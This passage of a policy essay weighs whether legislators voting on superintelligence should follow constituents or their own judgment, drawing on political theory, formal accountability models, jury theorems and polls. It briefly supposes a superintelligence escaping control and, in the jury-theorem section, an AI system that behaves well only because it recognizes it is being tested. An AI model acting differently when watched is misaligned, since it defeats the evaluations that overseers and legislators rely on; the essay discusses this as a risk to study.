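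The two sides were closer than the vote suggests. Gerry believed that the people could bind their representatives, but he did not think Tucker's wording would bind them. A member could still disregard an instruction, and voters could then refuse to re-elect him. Thomas Sumter, who like Tucker was from South Carolina, said that nobody intended anything stronger. Members of Congress are in roughly the same position today, since they can disregard their constituents' instructions but may lose re-election for it.

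Some of the objections were practical, and technology has weakened them. William Smith of South Carolina complained that instructions from distant states would arrive after the vote. Theodore Sedgwick of Massachusetts wondered how anyone would discover what a majority in so large a state wanted. A polling company can now find out in a few days, although the result depends on how it words the question.

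Thomas Hartley of Pennsylvania raised a more lasting difficulty, that if every member arrived with different instructions, there might be no majority for anything. Suppose one district instructs its member to support a ban on building superintelligence with life imprisonment for violators, another a ban with fines only, and a third a strict licensing system. All three districts want stricter limits than current law sets, but each member must vote against the other two proposals, so building superintelligence stays lawful. Members who can bargain might agree on a bill that all three districts prefer to current law.

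Madison asked what a member should do if he knew facts, unknown to his constituents, that convinced him their instruction would endanger the public. The restricted emergency plans in Alex Sobel's bill could put members in that position. This is a good reason not to bind them in advance, although a legislator could also cite secret evidence to excuse a vote she could not defend in public.

Jeremiah Wadsworth of Connecticut said he had known representatives who disobeyed instructions and were warmly re-elected, while others who obeyed against their own opinion were despised. This is one man's recollection, from a time when a much smaller share of people could vote, but it is some evidence that voters who give an instruction may later be glad their representative ignored it.

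### Consent to risk

A more recent argument for following the public rests on consent rather than on the public's wisdom. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reports that prominent researchers regard building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent as an impermissible imposition. The same principle applies in medicine, where a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if she is right that the operation is worth the risk. By the same reasoning, if superintelligence could kill people or take control away from them, a legislature would be wrong to authorize it over their refusal.

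Better judgment might not be enough to justify authority over others. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to assume that knowing more gives someone the right to command. Rost is asking whether a superintelligent system could legitimately govern people, but Estlund's point applies equally to legislators and the scientists who advise them.

Taken literally, however, the consent argument would give everyone a veto. The surgeon needs agreement from one patient, whereas superintelligence would affect about eight billion people, and some of them will always refuse. Governments also expose objectors to risk all the time, for example when they license a nuclear power station or route aircraft over houses. A campaigner might reply that a majority's agreement is enough. Majority rule may be a fair way to settle the matter, but if 55% agree, the other 45%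 have still not consented.

A ban also carries risks for people who have not consented to it, such as a woman with an incurable disease that a superintelligence might learn to treat. Many people think that exposing someone to a new danger is worse than failing to rescue them from an existing one. If that is right, the woman's claim is weaker than the objectors'. Someone who cares only about the number of lives saved or lost will not accept that difference.

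A more modest principle still holds. The graver a risk is, and the harder it is for people to escape, the more public agreement a government should have before imposing it. Superintelligence would rank near the top on both counts. Under this principle, public refusal counts heavily against authorization, but public approval doesn't oblige anyone to build. Since the risk would be worldwide, a popular vote in the United States would leave about 96% of the people affected with no say.

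### What representatives owe when they disagree

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued that both sides of the dispute were partly right. To represent people is to make them present where they are absent. A member who only passes on messages is not really acting for anyone, and one who ignores his constituents has not made them present. Pitkin gives the example of a man who attends a financial conference for a friend who is bad with numbers. He should not panic at the figures as his friend would, but he is still there to serve his friend's interests.

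The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Hanna Pitkin's conclusion that a representative need not literally follow his constituents' wishes, but those wishes must remain "potentially relevant". Constituents therefore cannot demand obedience in everything, and a representative cannot be persistently at odds with them. When he does depart from their wishes, he must explain to them how his vote serves their interest.

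Suppose a legislator votes to authorize superintelligence although 60% of her district opposes it. If she explains that scientists agree it is safe, she answers constituents who feared an accident, but not those who fear losing their work or who don't want machines to run their country, even safely. Pitkin would expect her to address them too. A weakness of the duty to give reasons is that somebody must decide whether the reasons are good enough, and the voters can do so only at the next election, after the vote has taken effect.

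Andrew Rehfeld, another political theorist, thinks that the words "trustee" and "delegate" combine three separate questions. In *Representation Rethought* (2009), he separates whether a lawmaker aims at the good of everyone or only of some, whether she relies on her own judgment or someone else's, and how much the threat of losing office influences her. Two answers to each question give eight types. The examples below apply them to superintelligence.

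| Whose good | Whose judgment | Moved by threat of defeat? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country's | Her own | No | Votes to authorize because she thinks the country will gain, though it will cost her the seat |
| The country's | Her own | Yes | Reaches the same view but delays until voters are less hostile |
| The country's | Others' | No | Retiring, she follows a national scientific panel |
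| The country's | Others' | Yes | Follows a national poll, partly to avoid defeat |
| Her district's | Her own | No | Retiring, she opposes a system that she thinks will ruin local employers |
| Her district's | Her own | Yes | Opposes it for the same reason, and would relent if local voters threatened to remove her |
| Her district's | Others' | No | Retiring, she keeps a promise to follow a local poll |
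| Her district's | Others' | Yes | Follows the local poll to keep her seat |

The usual picture of a trustee is the top row, and the usual picture of a delegate is the bottom one. Many legislators fall between the two. When Andy Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, he was pursuing the national interest, but partly on the Institute's judgment. His choice was between deferring to experts and deferring to voters, so asking him to "use his own judgment" would not address it. Rehfeld's scheme shows that someone can reject local self-interest without rejecting public opinion, which Burke's speech makes hard to see. The scheme does not determine which type is best.

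Jane Mansbridge's *Rethinking Representation* (2003) distinguishes four forms of representation, based on how representatives and voters actually deal with each other. In promissory representation, voters judge members by the promises they made at the last election, such as a pledge to ban superintelligence. In anticipatory representation, a member does what she thinks voters will approve of at the next election. She might authorize a system that 60% of voters oppose today, because she expects cheap medicine from it to win them over within two years.

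A gyroscopic representative follows her own principles and common sense. Voters control her by choosing someone who already thinks as they do. Surrogate representation occurs when a legislator speaks for people outside her district. An MP might speak for people in Kenya or Bangladesh who would bear the risks of a superintelligent system built in Britain, but they can't vote her out. Neither can donors from outside her district, whom she may also come to regard as constituents.

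Mansbridge later contrasted two ways of controlling a representative, which the encyclopedia describes. Under the sanctions model, voters watch their representative closely and punish her for bad behavior. Under the selection model, they focus on choosing someone who already shares their aims, and expect her to explain what she does. Selection looks more useful for an authorization vote, because punishment comes after the vote and may be too late. But selection requires voters to learn how a candidate thinks about catastrophic risk before they elect her, and most campaigns give them little chance to.

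### Ends, means and acceptable risk

The philosopher Thomas Christiano, quoted in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *values only voting* (2017), has proposed that citizens set society's aims and legislators devise the means, because judging means takes expertise in economics and other fields that most citizens will never have. On this view, a legislator is a delegate about aims and a trustee about means.

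The proposal fits part of the decision well. The chance that a particular system would escape control is a matter of fact, even if nobody knows the answer, and constituents' wishes can't settle it. A legislature can question people who have tested the system and compare their estimates with those of their critics.

But an estimate does not settle what to do. Suppose a legislature concludes that a system has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, and otherwise brings a benefit worth *B*. Let *L* be the size of the loss in a disaster. Someone who simply weighs expected gains against expected losses will accept the system when

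(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*, or equivalently *p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

A constituent who thinks the disaster would be 99 times as bad as the benefit is good will accept any risk below 1%. Her neighbor, who thinks it would be 9,999 times as bad, will accept only a risk below 0.01%. If experts convince both of them that the true risk is 0.5%, she will accept it and her neighbor will refuse, even though they agree on all the facts. A third person may refuse any risk to human survival, however small.

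Expertise in AI cannot show which of them is right, because they disagree about values. A legislator who declares a system "safe enough" has both estimated the risk and chosen how much risk to accept. Under Christiano's division, the legislator should publish the estimate and leave the choice to the public. This is hard in practice because people struggle to say whether they would accept a risk of one in a thousand but not one in a hundred, and they never vote on that question in general elections.

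The line between ends and means is also less clear than the formula implies. If experts' estimates of *p* differ a hundredfold, a legislator's choice of whom to believe can reflect how cautious she wants to be. Voters may also care about the means themselves. Many would accept a system controlled by a public body but not one controlled by a single company, even if the two were equally safe.

### Blind deference

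Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objects to arrangements that expect citizens to accept whatever someone else decides. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), she distinguishes three ways deference can be blind. It is informationally blind if a citizen knows nothing about the issue, and reflectively blind if she has no reason for choosing the person she defers to. It is politically blind if she has no reason to expect that person's decisions to match those she would make herself if she had the relevant information and had thought the matter through.

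Lafont worries only about politically blind deference, in which a voter has no assurance that her representative shares her values. A voter who knows nothing about AI can sensibly rely on a legislator who does share them, because the legislator will probably decide as the voter would have if she had studied the question. A voter who chooses her representative by tossing a coin lacks that assurance, and so does one who chose an excellent health campaigner without knowing the campaigner's views on human extinction. Many votes for Congress and Parliament are probably blind in this way about superintelligence.

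Lafont argues that blind deference to a representative is not self-government, even if voters chose her freely and can remove her later. In her view, citizens who authorized a dictator would not be governing themselves merely because they could change their minds. She was replying to Mansbridge, whom she took to think that a revocable authorization avoids blind deference. With superintelligence, even that safeguard might fail, because voters who remove a legislator may not be able to reverse what she authorized.

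Lafont's objection does not make her a supporter of referendums, because a citizen on the losing side has to accept the majority's decision and may have no more reason to expect agreement from the majority than from a legislature. *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?* describes her objection as covering deference to majorities, experts and randomly selected citizens. It therefore also applies to the randomly selected assemblies that Hélène Landemore favors.

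Lafont wants public argument because people who would impose a policy on others owe them a justification that takes their views seriously, however wrongheaded those views seem. Scientists can save time by ignoring an opinion that the evidence has long disproved. A legislature cannot treat opponents of superintelligence that way, because it would be coercing them as well as disagreeing with them.

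Critics doubt that ordinary citizens can do so much of the work. Christiano, in *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, points out that they often know little about politics and seem to decide on slim grounds. Lafont could answer that lacking information is acceptable if citizens have trustworthy people to rely on. This answer is reasonable for familiar issues on which parties have known positions, but it is weaker for superintelligence, on which members of the same party disagree and many have expressed no opinion.

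### When legislators and the public disagree

Burke would defend legislators who authorized superintelligence when most people opposed it, if they had weighed the evidence honestly. Mill would ask whether they had told voters their views beforehand, and whether the public's opposition was a deep conviction. Pitkin would require them to explain their vote. The consent argument counts against the vote even if the explanation is good.

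A party can win an election on many issues even if every voter opposes one of its policies, so members can't show that voters support their position on superintelligence just by pointing out that they won. For example, suppose five voters care equally about taxes, health care and superintelligence. Three agree with Party A on taxes and health care but oppose its plan to build superintelligence. The other two agree with Party B on everything, including its opposition to the plan. If each voter chooses the party they agree with on more issues, Party A wins by three to two even though all five oppose its plan.

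The members might also say that the public is uninformed. Christiano (2019) accepts in *Democracy, Participation, and Information* that between 30% and 60% of people surveyed get basic political questions wrong. He replies that people rely on doctors and mechanics whose reasoning they cannot follow, usually with good results. A constituent who opposes superintelligence because researchers she trusts have warned against it may therefore have a reasonable opinion that she can't defend in detail. A legislature that thinks the public lacks information can also supply it and ask again, and if people still refuse, ignorance is no longer a good explanation.

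Pevnick makes a better case for the legislators in *The Epistemic Appeal of Representative Democracy*. He argues that regular elections lead representatives to decide more carefully and with more information than the people who would decide under rival systems. A voter in a referendum has little reason to read a safety report, since her vote will almost certainly not change the result, while a legislator who may have to answer for her vote has much more reason to read it. The legislator's incentive is weaker, though, if the benefits of superintelligence would arrive before the next election and the dangers after it.

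Legislators may also be captured, meaning that they serve an industry they are supposed to regulate. Besides needing campaign money, a member may hope for a job with an AI company when she leaves office. Constituents can't easily distinguish a captured legislator from an honest trustee, because both will say that they have studied the evidence and that the public is mistaken. Suspicion is strongest when a legislator's judgment favors the people who fund her.

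If most people want superintelligence and the legislature keeps it illegal, the same replies support those who want it legalized. Winning an election on taxes gives legislators no mandate for a ban either. The public may understand well what it hopes to gain, and legislators may be protecting professions or companies that a superintelligence would put out of business. Members who refuse to legalize it owe the public reasons just as much as members who vote to approve it.

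A vote to authorize superintelligence may be harder to reverse than a vote to ban it, because a newly elected legislature can lift a ban, but it may be impossible to switch off a system that the previous legislature authorized.

### Irreversibility and double consent

This difference weakens the case for trustee representation in votes to authorize superintelligence. Hartley told the First Congress that voters need not bind their representatives because they could remove them at the next election. His argument assumes that removing a legislator helps remedy what she did, but if the damage is permanent, voters have real control only before the vote.

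But irreversibility also weakens the case for delegate representation. Madison relied on the public correcting itself over time, which it cannot do if it makes an irreversible decision in a moment of enthusiasm. If neither legislators nor voters can undo a mistaken approval, there is a case for requiring both to agree. Under this double-consent rule, superintelligence would stay illegal unless the legislature voted to authorize it and a majority approved it in a popular vote.

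Double consent, which requires both the legislature and the public to approve building, would reduce wrongful approvals but increase wrongful refusals. Suppose the legislature and the public each wrongly approve 20% of the time when building is a mistake, and each wrongly refuse 20% of the time when building is right. If their errors are independent, both will approve 4% of the time when building is a mistake, and at least one will refuse 36% of the time when it is right. Compared with leaving the decision to either alone, double consent cuts wrongful approvals by 16 percentage points and raises wrongful refusals by 16. If building is as likely to be right as wrong, the rule is worth having whenever a mistaken approval is worse than a mistaken refusal.

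The errors would not be independent, because legislators and voters would hear the same experts and see the same advertising. If they always made the same mistakes, the second vote would add nothing. A mistaken refusal may also be worse than it looks. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a two-year delay would lead to about 12 million deaths, which are irreversible too. A rival country might also use the delay to build a less safe system. The rule will therefore appeal to people who think the worst outcome of building superintelligence is far worse than these harms, but not to people who think the danger is small.

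Double consent could make both legislators and voters less careful. A legislator might approve a system she doubts, expecting the voters to stop it, while voters might approve it because they assume the legislature has checked that it is safe. The order of the votes would also matter. If the public approved the system first, legislators would find it hard to refuse, and their vote could become a formality. If the legislature voted first, it could publish its estimate of the risk and its reasons, and citizens could then decide whether the risk was acceptable. That order is closer to Christiano's division of labor, and it puts the discussion before the decision, as Burke wanted.

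The rule would also work only if legislators acted as trustees. If they voted as their constituents wished, the result would match the popular vote, apart from differences in how districts divide the electorate, and the legislative vote would not add a separate opinion.

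## Formal models of voters, politicians and accountability

Double consent works only if legislators vote by their own judgment, but a legislator may feel that doing so would risk her seat. Economists and political scientists have studied this conflict with formal models, which simplify voters and politicians enough that researchers can calculate how they would behave and how often they would decide correctly.

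### The politician and the judge

*The Politician and the Judge* (2004), by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, compares three ways of making a public decision. Citizens can vote on it directly, leave it to an official who faces re-election (a "politician"), or leave it to an official they can't remove (a "judge"). An appointed regulator with a secure job would also count as a judge in this sense.

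Their basic model has two periods with an election in between. Each period has a new choice between two options, one of which is better for the voters. Voters don't know which, but they lean toward one of them, and *p* is the probability that this popular option is right. Officials know which option is right. An official shares the voters' interests with probability π and otherwise prefers the wrong option. Each right decision scores 1 and each wrong one 0.

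If *p* = 0.6 and π = 0.7, citizens who vote directly choose the popular option twice and score 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 on average. A judge follows her own preference twice and scores 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. A politician who wants above all to stay in office panders in the first period, choosing the popular option whatever she believes, and scores 0.6. After re-election she faces no further election, so she follows her own preference and scores 0.7, for a total of 1.3.

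A politician who always panders in the first period is never the best of the three, because *p* + π lies between 2*p* and 2π. Voters do better with an official they can't remove if officials are more reliable than public opinion, and better deciding for themselves if officials are less reliable.

Elections help when the politician cares more about the decision than about her job. She then follows her own preference in the first period too, and is right 70% of the time. Voters don't find out whether she was right, but they see whether she chose the popular option. She does so 54% of the time. In 42% of all cases she shares voters' interests and the popular option is right, and in 12% she doesn't share them and it is wrong. A popular choice therefore raises the chance that she shares their interests to 0.42/0.54, or about 78%. An unpopular choice lowers it to about 61%, so voters do better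 to replace her with a newcomer, whose chance is 70%. This screening makes the second decision right 74.2% of the time and raises the expected number of right decisions over the two periods to 1.442.

It is a crude way to screen politicians. In 28% of cases, voters dismiss a politician who shared their interests and made the right choice, because that choice was unpopular.

The best result comes when voters are likely to learn how the first decision turned out before they vote again. Even a politician who doesn't share their interests then makes the right choice, because she wants to keep her job. The first decision scores 1 and the second 0.7, for a total of 1.7.

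| Who decides | First decision | Second decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, by direct vote | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| A politician who panders | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| An official voters can't remove | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| A politician who cares more about the decision than her job | 0.7 | 0.742 | 1.442 |
| A politician who wants to keep her job, when voters are likely to learn the result in time | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

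Whether a legislator makes the right choice depends on how much she wants to be reelected and how likely voters are to learn the result before the election. If a second term is worth three times as much to her as getting her way in the first, she makes the right choice whenever voters have more than a one-in-three chance of learning the result in time. If the chance is lower, she may pander.

Maskin and Tirole conclude that elected officials should make the most important decisions, because a politician who wants history to remember her is less likely to pander on a question of war than on a minor tax. They add that a direct vote may be even better. The more the first decision matters compared with later ones, the less voters gain from removing a bad official afterward. Authorizing superintelligence could matter so much more than any later decision that voters would gain almost nothing by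 doing so.

"The Politician and the Judge" (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) concludes that decisions should go to officials whom voters can't remove when the public knows little, the facts are hard to learn and results come slowly. All three conditions seem to hold for superintelligence. A politician who would lose her seat by acting on a safety report has less reason to read it, and more reason to pay for an opinion poll. Pevnick's argument that elections make representatives study a question therefore holds only if voters can tell in time whether their representatives decided well.

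The model counts only right and wrong decisions, so it leaves out whether people accept an unelected regulator's authority. It also assumes that officials know the right answer, which nobody does about superintelligence. If officials' information pointed to the right option only 75% of the time, the judge in the example would be right 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60% of the time, as often as the public.

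### Pandering and the electoral calendar

In 2001, Kenneth Shotts, Brandice Canes-Wrone and Michael Herron published a model of pandering by presidents, governors and other executives. Snyder (2011) illustrates it with Governor Earl Warren of California, who faced a difficult re-election race in 1950. Warren proposed that all state employees swear they were not Communists, seven months after denouncing a similar oath for university teachers. His later writings show that he knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment, but polls at the time showed that a frightened public wanted action.

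In this model, pandering depends on whether voters will see a policy's effects before they vote. A leader who makes an unpopular but correct choice early in her term has time for voters to change their minds, which she wouldn't have if she made it a month before the election. Shotts explained in Chipman's *Political Machinations* (2016) that the temptation to pander is strongest in a close race. A politician who is far ahead can do the right thing with little risk of losing, and one who is far behind may gamble on an unpopular policy that could change voters' minds. The model also allows a less familiar failure, in which an executive has electoral reasons to choose a policy that is both unpopular and wrong.

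In a later paper, which Snyder quotes, Shotts and Scott Ashworth described an "asymmetric burden of proof". Voters re-elect an incumbent who made the popular choice unless it turns out wrong, but they re-elect one who made the unpopular choice only if it turns out right. If a legislator is 80% sure that the unpopular option is right, and voters have a 50% chance of learning the truth before the election, the unpopular choice gives her a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of re-election and the popular one gives her 60%. If voters have a 90% chance of learning the truth, the figures become 72% and 28%. Voting as she believes improves her chance of re-election only when voters' chance of learning the truth is above 62.5%. Even if she were certain, it would have to be above 50%.

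Ashworth and Shotts found that more news coverage usually reduces pandering to voters, but not always. Commentators make mistakes, and a politician who fears mistaken criticism of a sound but unpopular decision may pander to avoid it. In some cases she is freer to do the right thing when the press criticizes only obvious errors.

Even rational voters sometimes reward a bad decision because they lack information, and stricter accountability then makes officials behave worse. Gersen and Stephenson (2023) call this problem "over-accountability."

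Warren acted alone, whereas an authorization vote would involve hundreds of members. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making*, a paper in *Constitutional Political Economy*, gives a reason to doubt that they would correct one another. In its model, each legislator has private evidence, and the legislators confer behind closed doors before choosing a policy. Under certain conditions, a member has an electoral reason to misreport her evidence so that her colleagues adopt the popular option. Pandering could therefore corrupt a legislature's deliberation as well as its votes. A member whose district opposed superintelligence might overstate a worrying test result in committee, and one whose district wanted it might leave the result out.

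Some theorists reject the usual account of pandering. In a draft by Kartik, Squintani and Tinn, two candidates who care only about winning commit to policies before the election. They exaggerate their private information instead of hiding it, and voters would be better off if the candidates pandered. In this model, a candidate for Congress with mildly worrying evidence about AI might promise a harsher ban than the evidence supports. The model concerns campaign promises, whereas Shotts and his colleagues studied incumbents' decisions.

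Maskin and Tirole also consider campaign promises. If candidates will promise anything to win and must then keep their word, voters get pandering in both periods. If candidates promise only what they believe in, voters learn a lot. Most candidates in the model share voters' interests and know the right option, so with enough candidates, the option that more of them promise is probably right. The pledges in the 2026 midterms would be good evidence about superintelligence only if candidates had studied it and were willing to lose an election over it.

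### When voters reward a trustee

In the models discussed so far, politicians choose how to behave and voters react. In *Delegates or trustees?* (2009), Fox and Shotts asked how voters' priorities lead politicians to act as delegates or trustees. The politicians in their model differ in competence and preferences. Voters who care most about competence encourage politicians to act as trustees, while those who care most about electing someone who shares their preferences encourage them to act as delegates.

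Voters are most likely to select for competence when they have little doubt about what a politician wants. If constituents don't know whether a legislator shares their values, her vote to authorize a superintelligent system they oppose may mean that she knows something they don't, or that she cares more about AI companies than about them. They can protect themselves by insisting that she vote as they wish. If they already know her values well, they can read the same vote as information about the system.

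Fox and Shotts also found that voters may reward a trustee who doesn't share their preferences. A legislator with a long record of enthusiasm for AI might vote to keep a ban after reading the safety tests. Because her constituents know she wanted the opposite, they learn more from her vote than from the same vote by a lifelong opponent of the technology.

A legislator who wants freedom to use her judgment therefore has a reason to make her values plain before the election. She could say how large a risk of disaster she would accept and which companies fund her campaign.

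### Results that come too late

None of these theorists was writing about superintelligence, and the main difficulty in applying their models to it is retrospective accountability, in which voters judge past decisions by their results. Voters can do this only if elections continue to be held and the results appear before one of them.

Suppose a legislator thinks a system has a 10% chance of ending elections forever, by killing people or taking power from them, and a 90% chance of making voters richer before they next vote. If she authorizes it, she will face voters again only if it goes well. She may fear the disaster for her own sake or her children's, but she need not fear that voters will punish her for it.

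If a legislature refuses to authorize superintelligence, voters never see any disaster the refusal prevented, but they will see what they missed if another country builds it safely. Events can therefore show that a refusal was wrong much more easily than that it was right. The reverse is true of an authorization that risks ending elections. A legislator who thought only about future results would lean toward authorization whatever the evidence, though current opinion may push her the other way if her constituents oppose building.

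Elections would continue after a smaller disaster. If a system caused a cyberattack that shut down hospitals, and voters traced it to the legislature's decision to authorize the system, they could remove the members who voted for it. But the benefits might come before the harm. If a system cured diseases in its first two years and escaped control in its sixth, the members who approved it would gain votes in the elections before it escaped.

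Models of more ordinary disasters suggest similar problems. Fox and Van Weelden (2015), in *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, describe a policymaker who can put effort into preventing a crisis or into things that benefit voters when no crisis comes. Voters see only the outcome. If the crisis is rare enough, he neglects prevention even when the crisis would be catastrophic, because he seldom loses his job for it. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, found that fully rational voters may keep re-electing politicians who they know spend too little on prevention, and would punish one who spent more. Politicians' motives are private in that model, so voters presumably suspect that a politician who spends more has other motives.

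Real voters may be less of an obstacle. *Experts and the politics of disaster prevention* reports that the political scientists Martin Gilens, Tali Mendelberg and Nicholas Short found strong support for prevention policies and for candidates who pursue them. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that majorities across the political spectrum shared this support, even when prevention involved trade-offs. These results make it more plausible that a legislator could vote for caution and keep her seat, but people who support prevention in a survey may still not give her credit when a disaster doesn't happen.

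A partial remedy is to let voters judge the decision before they can see its result. Maskin and Tirole argue that independent evaluators, such as the office that audits the US government, can better inform voters about officials' performance. Britain's AI Security Institute could do this by publishing, before the next election, whether the evidence had supported Parliament's vote. The evaluator should probably be unelected, because an elected one might also pander to voters.

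### How safe is safe enough

Maskin and Tirole's basic model treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad. For superintelligence, one may be much worse than the other, which would change the conclusion.

Let *s* be the chance that a system is safe, *G* the gain if it is and *L* the loss if it isn't, both compared with not building it. Weighing expected gains against expected losses, as before, makes building worthwhile only if *sG* > (1 − *s*)*L*, or equivalently

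*s* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

If the loss would be 19 times the gain (*L* = 19 and *G* = 1), building the system is worthwhile only if it has more than a 95% chance of being safe. At 96%, the expected value of building is 0.96 − 0.04 × 19 = 0.20. At 94% it is −0.20, so a majority's belief that a system is probably safe is not enough to justify building it.

The same numbers make it riskier to trust a legislator. Return to the chances used earlier, with a system that is safe with probability 0.6 and a legislator who shares voters' interests with probability 0.7. If she shares them, she finds out whether the system is safe and authorizes it only if it is, which is worth 0.6 on average. If she doesn't, assume that an AI company funds her and that she authorizes it regardless, which is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 19 = −7. Leaving the decision to her is worth

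0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × (−7) = −1.68.

Keeping an existing ban is worth 0, which is better for voters than letting an unreliable legislator decide. They should let her decide only if they are more than about 92% sure that she shares their interests. But if building is lawful and will go ahead unless the legislature stops it, doing nothing is worth −7, and voters do much better by letting the same legislator decide. The case for trustees is therefore much stronger in a vote to impose a ban than in a vote to lift one.

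Maskin and Tirole make a similar calculation for a majority whose choice might harm a minority. A direct vote is best when the majority's gain very probably outweighs the harm. As that becomes less likely, it becomes better to let a politician decide, and when it is less likely still, a judge. People in other countries and people not yet born would resemble a minority with no votes. On this reasoning, the more an authorization endangers them, the weaker the case for a national referendum.

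A legislature can also refuse now and vote again next year, an option left out of the comparison so far. Suppose that for the system with a 96% chance of being safe, which passed the test above, a year's delay would reduce the gain by a tenth, and research during that year would settle whether the system was safe. The legislature would then build only if it was safe, so waiting is worth 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.864, more than four times the 0.20 from building at once. Under these assumptions, building immediately makes sense only if the chance of safety is above about 99.5%.

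Research might be less conclusive than that. If it would identify half of all dangerous systems and never wrongly flag a safe one, waiting is worth 0.864 − 0.02 × 19 = 0.484, which is still better than building now. If the year would bring no new evidence, waiting only wastes time, and the legislature should build at once.

Even if research would settle the question, waiting could still be the worse choice for two reasons. First, a rival might cause the same disaster during the year. If building first would prevent that, a chance of about 3.3% is enough to make waiting worse. Second, the legislature might never reconsider its refusal. If the chance that it returns to the question is less than about 23%, building now is worth more. On these grounds, a ban that takes 60 senators or a two-thirds majority to lift is harder to justify than one that comes up for a vote every year, although the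 ban that is harder to lift protects better against a moment of enthusiasm.

Waiting also restores some accountability. If an election follows a refusal, voters can replace members they think are too cautious, and the new members can still authorize the system.

### Majorities and shared mistakes

A legislature or an electorate would have to decide whether the chance of safety was high enough. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 gives a reason to trust large numbers of people with such a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the theorem for a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If voters judge independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, then the majority's chance of being right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 100%.

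If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any one voter. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

If Condorcet's jury theorem applied, a referendum would be more likely to reach the right decision than a legislature unless legislators were much better judges than voters, and even a legislature of a few hundred would almost never be wrong. But the theorem requires votes to be independent, and a secret ballot doesn't ensure that. People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if they watch the same broadcast or read the same misleading report.

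*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that as a group with shared evidence grows, its chance of being right approaches, but never exceeds, the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If one expert briefing informs everyone, and such briefings mislead one time in five, neither 650 MPs nor 50 million voters can be right more than about 80% of the time.

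Majority voting can also fail when voters follow an opinion leader only some of the time. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge 2026) models voters who sometimes follow a leader, such as a newspaper, a party or a well-known scientist, and otherwise rely on private judgment. Suppose the leader and each voter's private judgment are right 60% of the time, and each voter follows the leader with probability 20%. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only if she ignores the leader and judges correctly, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. Because this is below half, the majority in a very large electorate will almost certainly be wrong whenever the leader is.

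| Number voting | Majority right if voters are independent | Majority right if one in five follows the same source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 72% |
| 101 | 98% | 74% |
| 435 (the US House) | Over 99.9% | 68% |
| Many millions | Nearly 100% | 60% |

When voters share a source, adding more of them makes the majority more reliable at first and then less, until an electorate of millions is no more reliable than one person. In this example, the leader decides the result in a huge electorate whenever more than one voter in six follows the leader. Karge shows that the correlation between any two votes is the square of the chance of following, so the one-in-five chance here gives a correlation of only 0.04, which a pollster might not notice.

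A legislature seems to do better in the table, but only if its members follow a common source no more often than the public does. They may well follow one more often, since the whole House of Commons could rely on a single assessment from the AI Security Institute. Members who obey their whips also add no judgment of their own, so if two disciplined parties hold every seat, the chamber holds closer to two independent opinions than 650. Delegates who copy their districts' views would repeat the public's mistakes.

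Separate briefings from experts who disagree would reduce the problem. Giving better-informed people more weight might also help. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) shows that an arbitrary series of independent voters is very unlikely to satisfy the theorem's conclusion, but that suitable weights can make it hold. Mill proposed a weighting scheme of this kind, with extra votes for educated citizens.

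The theorem's other requirement, that each voter is right more often than not, is also doubtful here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who generally judge well can be wrong more often than right when the evidence is misleading. Test results would be misleading in this way if an AI system behaved well because it recognized the tests. The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer, and the question of how much risk to accept may not have one.

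These error rates matter because of the 95% threshold for building. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before the vote. If a majority of 101 independent voters call it safe, they will be right about 98% of the time, which meets the threshold. With the shared source, the figure falls to about 74%, and adding millions more voters would lower it further.

Requiring a larger majority can help more than adding voters. In the example with a very large electorate, a dangerous system that the source wrongly calls safe gets 52% of the vote, while a safe one that the source rightly calls safe gets 68%. A 60% requirement blocks the first and passes the second. It also rejects a safe system that the source wrongly calls dangerous, but that system gets only 48% and would fail under simple majority rule too. If half of all voters followed the source, a dangerous system could get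 70%, so the requirement would have to be higher. On this reasoning, the majority needed for "strong public buy-in" depends on how many voters get their opinions from the same source.

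## Surveys of the public and of legislators

A legislator who votes as a delegate has to find out what her constituents want. Most polls on superintelligence show a majority against building it, but the size of that majority depends heavily on the alternatives that pollsters offer, and few voters seem to have thought about the question for long.

### The polls on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released the best-known poll alongside its Statement. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks" (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The description added that proponents expected enormous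 benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

The headline figure of 64% combines two answers that would lead to different votes. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. Another 16% had ambiguous views, and 16% accepted development under current conditions.

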